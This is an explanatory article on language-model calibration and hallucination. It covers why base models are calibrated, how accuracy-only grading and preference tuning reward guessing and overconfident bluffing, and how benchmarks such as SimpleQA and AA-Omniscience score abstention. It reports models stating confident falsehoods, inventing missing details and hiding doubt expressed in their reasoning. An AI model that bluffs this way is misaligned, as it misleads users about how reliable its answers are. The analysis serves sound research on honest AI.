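
Training differs from nature most in how receivers respond to bluffing. Plants that suffer from false alarms evolve to ignore them, and people discount the claims of an adviser they know exaggerates. A grader in training, however, often stays the same throughout. If it gives confident answers higher scores, it keeps doing so even after every answer has become confident, so bluffing still raises scores. Readers can adjust after release, but by then the model has already learned how to express confidence from a grader that didn't adjust.

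## Why are models calibrated before they are tuned?

During pretraining, the model only predicts text. No grader responds to how confident it sounds or rewards calibration, yet the probabilities that base models give to their answers are usually well calibrated.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is the probability it gives to each of the letters A to D. A model with 52 billion parameters also answered trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, then gave a probability that each answer was true. The answers it rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated and that its calibration was worse after the later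 stages of training.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern and offers an explanation: "Training optimizes what we measure, and we (generally) do not measure calibration." But developers don't aim for calibration in pretraining either, so the difference must come from what the pretraining loss happens to favour.

### Why misplaced confidence raises the loss

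Pretraining minimizes *cross-entropy*. At each position in a passage, this loss is −log of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. These losses add up to −log of the probability of the whole passage, so the loss also scores complete answers.

Suppose the training text contains many similar questions, and the model's favourite answer matches the text 60% of the time. If the model puts probability q on its favourite, the average loss from dividing its probability between that answer and all the others is

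L = −0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

| Probability on the favourite answer | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.696 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.848 |

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the average loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the true rate, here 60%. Moving from 60% to 99% lowers the loss by 0.5 when the answer is right but raises it by 3.7 when it is wrong. Exaggeration raises the expected loss at every level of confidence, whereas a fixed penalty for confident errors rewards exaggeration above some threshold.

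Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time. Lowering the top answer's probability to 60% whenever it is 70% would reduce the loss by about 0.02 per question. Pretraining is long and optimizes only for lower loss, so it should already have made such a simple correction.

This pressure weakens as the model gets closer to calibration, so small errors can persist. The possible reduction in loss shrinks roughly with the square of the error, and correcting an error of one percentage point lowers the loss by only about 0.0002.

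The pressure also depends on developers caring about the loss itself. Some image classifiers are badly overconfident even though they are also trained with a proper loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who judge classifiers by their error rate and keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it starts to rise.

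### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far treats an answer as one unit. Nakkiran and colleagues try to explain why calibration would extend to meaning, so that the combined probability of every wording of "Paris" matches how often Paris is right. They fully prove only one of the three steps in their explanation.

The proved step links calibration to what they call *local loss optimality*. Consider an adjustment that multiplies the probability of every wording of the model's favourite answer by eᵗ, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The value of t may depend only on how confident the model is. If the model's confidence is c and the share of right answers is a, then increasing t from zero initially changes the average loss at the rate

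c − a

Making t negative lowers the loss of an overconfident model, and making it positive lowers the loss of an underconfident one. When c equals a, no small change in t lowers the loss, and because the loss curve is convex, no larger change does either. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The theorem holds for any way of grouping texts into answers, and the researchers also prove a version for models that are only nearly calibrated.

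Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining removes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. A model can meet this condition without being the best possible predictor. A related theorem about neural networks gives partial support, but nobody has proved the assumption for language models.

The remaining question is which adjustments are easy for a model to make. To make its top answer, Paris, less likely overall, a model has to change the probability of its first token, before it has named any city. An answer beginning with "The" might go on to name Paris or Lyon. So at every point in the answer, the model needs to estimate how likely it is to end up naming Paris. The researchers prove that a small circuit could use these estimates to make the adjustment. This shows that a model could represent the adjustment, but not that it would learn to do so in training.

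Together, the steps predict that a base model will be calibrated when it can infer the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the right answer. Researchers can therefore predict, without an answer key, whether a model is calibrated on a set of questions.

### Testing the explanation on over 650 combinations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered math problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for math only, after writing out their reasoning. Combining models, datasets and answer styles gave over 650 tests.

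In each test, the researchers took up to 10,000 questions and showed the model five worked examples before each one. They sampled 50 answers to each question using the model's own probabilities. For short or reasoned math answers, a program extracted the final result. For the others, a separate language model extracted the core of each answer and, on factual questions, judged which answers meant the same thing. The researchers used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

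Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, by contrast, had found that calibration improved with size. A small model may answer far fewer questions correctly than a large one, but its sampled answers also vary more.

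Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Reasoning before answering broke calibration on math problems in both base and tuned models. Base models became underconfident, while tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

Underconfidence arises when samples disagree but the most common answer is nearly always right. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions reach the correct number and the other 20 contain various slips. The measured confidence is 60%, but if most questions look like this, the most common answer is almost always right. The 60% figure is still accurate for a reader who sees one solution picked at random, so the model is underconfident only for a reader who takes the most common answer.

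The theory predicts poor calibration when a model reasons before answering, because the model usually cannot predict in advance what answer it will reach. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from a GSM8K question alone, in each of three answer styles. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. The failures were the cases with reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences. This is a correlation across 15 cases on one dataset, but it tests the proposed mechanism more directly than comparing base and tuned models does.

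### One model at three stages

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, the same model after supervised tuning, and the supervised model after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a form of preference training. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated.

This fits the theory, since supervised tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, while the DPO loss is not a proper scoring rule for answers. But the comparison covers only one line of models, and the training data changed along with the loss.

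A proper loss also doesn't guarantee calibration, because it only makes a model match the text it trains on. Nakkiran and colleagues expect even base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because those questions differ from most of the training text. Supervised tuning uses a narrow set of example answers, and a model can match them well while getting worse at other tasks.

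*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides some evidence of this. The study had models make random choices with given probabilities and measured how far the choices departed from the target, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. A Mistral model whose tuning reportedly involved only supervised examples scored 0.26 worse than its base version. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the error grew at every stage after pretraining. A Qwen base model scored 0.203, a version trained further on text prediction scored 0.168, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. Making random choices on request is a different skill from calibration, and the base models were not reliable at it either. Still, the Qwen comparison suggests that instruction tuning causes the damage, rather than extra training in general.

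### Why a calibrated text predictor writes falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a calibrated text predictor will state some falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true.

Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of examples seen exactly once to estimate how often the next example will be something new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Real text would include those birthdays, so a model that imitates real text will give dates for these people too. Because birthdays follow no pattern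 it could use, it will pick the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

In a simplified setting where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, Kalai and colleagues show that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, s is 0.20 and E is 364. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. At least 18% of the model's responses about birthdays would be false, close to the 20% given by the rule of thumb that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once. The bound is also nearly tight, because a calibrated method exists whose error rate is at most about s.

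The proof uses the model to classify statements, calling those above a certain probability true and the rest false. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus small corrections. Nothing distinguishes a true birthday the model hasn't seen from a false one, so the classifier must often fail, and the model must therefore write errors.

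A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", which the theorem counts as a valid response. But it would then write "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, which would make δ large. δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the threshold and how often such statements appear in real text. As explained earlier, pretraining keeps δ small because, if δ were not zero, scaling the probability of all those statements by a single factor would lower the loss. The pressure toward calibration therefore also leads the model to produce falsehoods.

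Kalai and colleagues conclude that we should expect a model trained to avoid falsehoods to be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such a model can still state its confidence honestly, because δ measures how closely a model's output resembles its training text. A model that admits ignorance more often than people do in writing departs from that text, but its admissions can all be accurate. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, though they argue that most benchmarks discourage it.

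The bound is a minimum and applies only to facts that follow no pattern. It does not predict errors about country capitals, which appear many times in training data and which models rarely get wrong. But models have invented many book and article references, even though real ones tend to appear repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be because neural networks store lists of references poorly.

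Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the previous one. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, false records rose from about 0 to 50% of the output. The rate of false records can stay below the share of facts seen once because these models were not perfectly calibrated, and their miscalibration grew with that share.

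They then deliberately miscalibrated models. Near the end of tuning a small language model on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times. The model became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced roughly 40% fewer falsehoods, with little change in its accuracy when they prompted it for specific facts. The method was less effective on GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Late repetition increased its falsehoods, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

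### Why calibrated probabilities are not an honest report

A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 0.3%, which is roughly the chance that the date is right. But a reader who asks once sees a single date, worded just like the model's answer for Einstein's birthday. That answer is a bluff because it presents a guess as knowledge, even though the probabilities behind it are calibrated.

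If asked 50 times, the model would give about 47 different dates for the unknown person and nearly always the same date for Einstein. This agreement between answers is a cue but not yet a signal, because pretraining produced it for lowering the loss, not for informing a reader. A reader can see it only by sampling many answers.

Asking a base model how sure it is works much less well. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared several ways of measuring confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence in all four options for each question. The table gives the calibration error for the largest base model in each of three families.

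| Base model | Probability of each option's letter | Probability that the option is "true" | Stated percentage | Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The Gemma model's probabilities were off by 4 to 10 points on average, while the percentages it stated were off by 52. Cross-entropy helps explain the gap. When a base model completes "I am this sure:" with "90%", it is predicting the number a writer would put there. In the training text, such numbers reflected the writer's knowledge, not the model's. A model can therefore predict them well without using any estimate of its own chance of being right.

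Tuning made both kinds of confidence less well calibrated. Across six models, the calibration error of the letter probabilities was 0.04–0.10 before tuning and 0.11–0.42 afterwards in the usual chat format. The error of stated percentages rose from 0.17–0.52 to 0.41–0.71. Most of the increase in the letter-probability error came from the tuning itself, and a smaller part came from the chat format. The tuned models also assigned higher confidence to the same answer when it appeared as their own reply than when a user had suggested it. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

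Tuning can also make the spread of a model's sampled answers less informative about whether they are right. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 12 answers per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and used their spread to predict which were right. On TriviaQA, the base model's AUROC was 0.875 when they asked the same question 12 times and 0.881 when they asked six rewordings twice each. Rewording raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. Repeating one wording had hidden some of the chat model's uncertainty, but even with rewording, the spread of its answers predicted correctness less well than the base model's.

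## Why does grading only right answers favour bluffing?

Pretraining penalizes misplaced confidence at every token, but much of the later grading, both in reinforcement learning and on public benchmarks, checks only whether the final answer is right. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None gave a correct answer, such as the Production Guild of Great Britain, or honestly said "I don't know".

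### What a guess is worth

Under accuracy-only grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. A model that guessed the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would get about three right and the rest wrong, but would score higher than a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

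Kalai and colleagues prove that when only right answers earn points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. There are finitely many possible answers and one of them must be right, so at least one has a chance above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

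p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L).

| Cost of an error, L | Guessing pays above | 20% guess | 60% guess | 80% guess | 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the 20% guess scores an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so abstaining is much better. A grader can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for "I don't know". Credit of 0.75 for abstaining leads to the same choices as a penalty of 3 for errors, because in both cases answering scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

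Developers can also put the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two methods that give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed negative reward for an error. TruthRL sets the penalty at 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several penalties. But Damani and colleagues give a reason to reward guesses during training. A model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and then it can't learn to solve them.

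The pressure to guess is strongest when the guess is likely to be right. In the simplest model of training, which follows the replicator equation, the odds of guessing rather than abstaining grow at a rate equal to the chance of being right. Starting from equal shares, guessing reaches 99% after about 6 units of training when that chance is 80%, 23 units when it is 20%, and nearly 1,700 units when it is 1 in 365, as with a stranger's birthday. If a model makes eight attempts at that birthday, there is a 98% chance that all eight are wrong. They then score the same as eight abstentions, so comparing them provides no training signal.

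Accuracy-only training puts little direct pressure on how a model answers questions it has almost no chance of guessing correctly. If the model bluffs on those too, the bluffing probably spread from questions where guesses sometimes succeed, because the same parameters produce both sets of answers.

### Confidence as an unselected trait

A model can bluff by guessing when it should abstain, or by stating 95% confidence in an answer that has a 20% chance of being right. Accuracy-only training favours guessing, but the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. A model that names a station for *To Serve and Protect* gets the same reward whether it adds "20% sure" or "95% sure".

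The reward therefore can't by itself explain why models overstate their confidence, but it also doesn't correct those that do. One likely source is the model's habits before this training, since even large base models state badly calibrated percentages. Those habits can also grow stronger when the reward doesn't depend on them, because training with the ordinary gradient increases the gap between the most common top-scoring behaviour and the others. Suppose, as a simplified case, that half of a model's answers are right, and that 80% of the right ones are labelled "95% sure" and the rest "60% sure". If training adjusts the two kinds of right answer and the wrong answers separately, then by the time 95% of answers are right, about 93% of the right ones have the higher label.

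Bluffing may also arise because doubt goes along with failure. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a math problem. Four reach the right answer and end with "90% sure", and four go wrong and end with "50% sure" because the model noticed a gap in its reasoning. Training reinforces everything in the successful attempts and discourages everything in the failed ones, so "90% sure" becomes more common and "50% sure" less common. The better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the more consistently training pairs high numbers with reward. If the model doesn't learn to keep the number tied to its reasoning, it may end up saying "90% sure" more often everywhere.

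Agreement among samples is different, because accuracy-only training does select for it. Suppose that on some type of question, a model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. If it gives the favourite on a share q of its attempts, its average reward is

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. If a model gives the favourite with probability q, its expected accuracy rises until q = 1. Giving the two answers in proportion to their chances earns 0.52, and always giving the favourite earns 0.60. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives the favourite a probability of exactly 60%. So accuracy-only training pushes a model towards giving the same answer every time, even though that answer is still right only 60% of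 the time. Anyone who then samples the model 50 times to gauge its confidence will see 50 identical replies. The information that made the base model calibrated is no longer visible in its answers, although some of it may remain inside the network.

If starting habits explain most of the overconfidence in stated numbers, accuracy-only training should leave those numbers much the same. If the association with failure matters more, training should raise them.

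### Calibration before and after

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared supervised tuning with accuracy-only training. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each on 500 examples of one task, either answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge or judging whether a message to a chatbot was safe. They tested each model on the task's dataset and on a second dataset it had not trained on. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the token stating its choice, such as "B" or "unsafe".

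The table averages their results over the three models and four datasets.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 80% | 0.18 |
| After supervised tuning | 83% | 0.06 |
| After accuracy-only training | 86% | 0.13 |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement in calibration from accuracy-only training came from the models getting more answers right. Their confidence barely changed. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 98% before training and about 99% afterwards.

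Yaldiz and colleagues then checked whether the starting models ever gave less certain answers that reinforcement learning could have strengthened. They sampled 64 attempts at each question, and the chosen option had a probability above 0.99 in 95 to almost 100% of attempts. They rightly conclude that training had no calibrated attempts to strengthen, but more varied attempts wouldn't have helped either, because the reward depended only on whether the choice was right.

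Another of their experiments shows that the certainty comes from the written reasoning. They replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from a different question that argued for the opposite choice. The model switched its answer in 92 to 100% of cases and was again almost certain of it. This supports Damani and colleagues' point that a reasoning model's final answer mostly copies a conclusion it has already reached.

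This also complicates the comparison with supervised tuning. The supervised models answered immediately, while the others reasoned first, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning before answering breaks calibration even in base models. Some of the gap between 0.06 and 0.13 may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the reward. Comparing the first and last rows avoids this problem, and that comparison is the one that fits the idea of an unselected trait. It still concerns token probabilities in one small family of models, not numbers the models stated.

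Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't ensure calibrated numerical confidence statements, and that the resulting models are systematically overconfident. This fits either explanation, because the models may already have been overconfident before this training.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy-only training worsens calibration, leaving models too confident in wrong answers, and argues mathematically that maximizing accuracy conflicts with minimizing calibration error. There would be no such conflict if this training put no pressure on confidence. The 60% example predicts a conflict when confidence is measured by agreement among samples. If the model instead states its confidence as a number, the conflict would have to arise indirectly, for instance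 because right answers tend to come with high numbers.

So the evidence doesn't settle how much accuracy-only training adds to overconfidence. In the Amazon experiment, such training added about one point, but those models had almost no room to become more confident. Training a model whose stated confidence varies widely at the start would be a better test.

### Abstention before and after

Accuracy-only grading acts directly on abstention, so the prediction is firmer here. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight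 or say the dose depends on it.

The researchers also made unanswerable versions of math and science problems by deleting the background information and keeping only the final question. A smaller language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 were built from ordinary chat models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 respectively. On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the chat models. They were worse at abstaining even in math and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and solved the resulting problem.

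That 24% figure is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning written by other models, not by reinforcement learning on their own answers. They may have picked up the habit of always answering from those models, whose training did reward right answers, or from training examples that included few unanswerable problems.

A more direct test used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, the models became better at abstaining during supervised tuning and preference training, then worse after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Results were consistent in a 70-billion-parameter version. This pattern fits the arithmetic, but the last stage also trained the models on math and on following precise instructions, so the reward was not the only change.

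Supervised tuning, like reinforcement learning, can suppress abstention. Tülu's abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during this stage, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the reasoning models' limit on reasoning tokens from 512 to 4,096. More reasoning made s1.1 more accurate on answerable questions, but on unanswerable ones it abstained about as often in one math dataset and less often in another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

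The models' written reasoning often contained doubt that was missing from their final answers. This fits the definition of a bluff, since the model had produced the relevant information but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. But doubt in the reasoning is not a reliable sign of ignorance. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubt as abstention, the models also appeared to abstain on more questions they should have answered. This was especially true of s1.1, whose developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work.

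Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when a prompt described when not to answer, without refusing many more answerable questions. So the models could still abstain, and training had mainly changed how often they did so unprompted. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well.

### How benchmarks select between models

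Benchmark scores influence which version of a model developers release. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks, taken from four leaderboards in mid-2025. The benchmarks covered science and math exams, programming, and following instructions. Nine of the ten marked each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An admission of ignorance could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

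Some benchmarks give credit for abstaining. A test of social bias in one of the same collections includes questions where "unknown" is the correct choice, because the text doesn't say who committed a crime. Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests have little influence when most of the scores developers publish favour guessing. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, records abstentions separately from errors, but developers often report only the accuracy score.

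Two OpenAI models show the effect clearly. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
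| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini in the first comparison, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.09 points per error would reverse the order.

The second comparison shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When the prompt asked it to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions in the set, but its share of right answers rose by less than 6 points. Only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it had given without that prompt. A benchmark that counts only right answers would still give the model a lower score for abstaining.

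### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They tested the idea on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Kalai and colleagues first added a simple check to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it said "I don't know". The table shows the results when no scoring rule was stated. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores they report with and without a one-point penalty.

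| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors and one in seven of the right answers. Most users would probably accept that trade. But on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, the check would lower GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer competing for rank would leave it out. If the leaderboard deducted 1 point per error, the check would raise GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

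The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, the check raised every score slightly, and GPT-5's rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

The result when errors aren't penalized depends on a change in the method. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so instead of turning disagreements into "I don't know", the model picked the better of its two answers. That is a fair use of the extra computation, but it means the check helped because it could adapt to the scoring rule. A penalty was enough to favour the original check, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. Stating the rule also lets one model do well both on tests that reward guessing and on tests that penalize it.

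Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without any check. With a 1-point penalty for errors, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt contained nothing about scoring and 0.18 when it included the rule. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. In all but one case, raising the stated threshold made the models abstain more.

The models still didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by refusing every question. The prompt stated the exact confidence they needed to answer, but they answered questions on which their chance of being right was much lower.

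Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states a threshold measures behaviour in an unusual situation. Testers could instead choose a suitable penalty for each question and leave it unstated, which would also test whether the model can judge how serious an error would be. For example, a wrong weight limit for a lift could injure someone, while a wrong acronym does little harm. But these penalties are hard to set, and people would disagree about them.

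The scheme also sorts replies only into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A reply such as "I would guess KVOS" has to be graded as one of these, although it may be the most honest and useful reply. If the stated threshold is 75%, a model that is 70% sure should abstain, and the user loses an answer that is probably right.

### Benchmarks that penalize errors

By late 2026, at least one prominent benchmark penalized errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with questions on over 40 topics. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and scores zero for declining. This is the rule with L = 1, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The final score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gives as many wrong answers as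 right ones. According to Artificial Analysis's launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

The company also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't answer correctly. An article on the company's benchmarks, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, gives the example of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which answered 54% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 88%, so its score was only 13, though this was still the best among the models compared.

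The best score on the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, has since risen from 4.8 at launch to 44, for GPT-6 Astra. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. So models can make fewer errors without giving up right answers, unlike with the two-answer check. These figures can't show how much of the progress came from developers responding to the benchmark, because the models also improved in many other ways.

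Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), released in October, dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. It answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but the answers it gives are more likely to be right. Fable 5.1 would rank above it if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

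A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself, since a model can reach zero by refusing every question. On the first version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion parameters. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. Argon isn't among the top three for net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

The company's main ranking, which combines nine benchmarks, gives these results some weight. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total, and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%. Together, these two measures can penalise guessing heavily. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong, and declines the remaining 20%, turning one abstention into a guess would raise its combined score only if the guess had at least a 77% chance of being right.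 But a developer can still raise the total by encouraging guesses on other benchmarks. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, counts for another 10% and marks answers only right or wrong.

In another of the company's tests, which is not part of the main ranking, models produce legal documents. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages a model from padding a good document with invented details, but not from making a hopeless attempt, because a failed document and no document both score zero.

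None of these scores depends on stated confidence. On AA-Omniscience, a model loses a point for a wrong answer whether it calls the answer certain or a guess. The benchmark selects for knowing when to decline, but it doesn't penalize a model for attaching "99% sure" to every answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, the 2,500-question benchmark from which HLE-Diamond comes, reports calibration as well as accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues surveyed it in 2025, no model answered more than 30% of the questions correctly, and most had a calibration error above 70%, meaning they stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Accuracy was still the main score, so a model could rank first even if its calibration was the worst.

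Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, while one that was always right but stated 0% would have an error of 100%. They add that many applications would do better to withhold a doubtful answer than to show it with a low confidence score that users may ignore. The first model would be useless as a source of facts but would never have bluffed, so whether it counts as a failure depends on what the benchmark is for.

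## Do human and machine judges reward overconfidence?

Benchmarks and accuracy-only training both need an answer key. Much of what people ask a chatbot to do has none, such as drafting a letter, explaining a contract or giving advice about a job. For these requests, developers ask a judge, who may be a person or another model, which of two answers is better. Preference training then shifts the model towards the judge's choices. In signalling terms, the judge is the receiver. If judges tend to pick the answer that sounds surer when they can't check either one, the model will learn to sound sure. Psychologists had studied this tendency in people long before anyone trained a chatbot.

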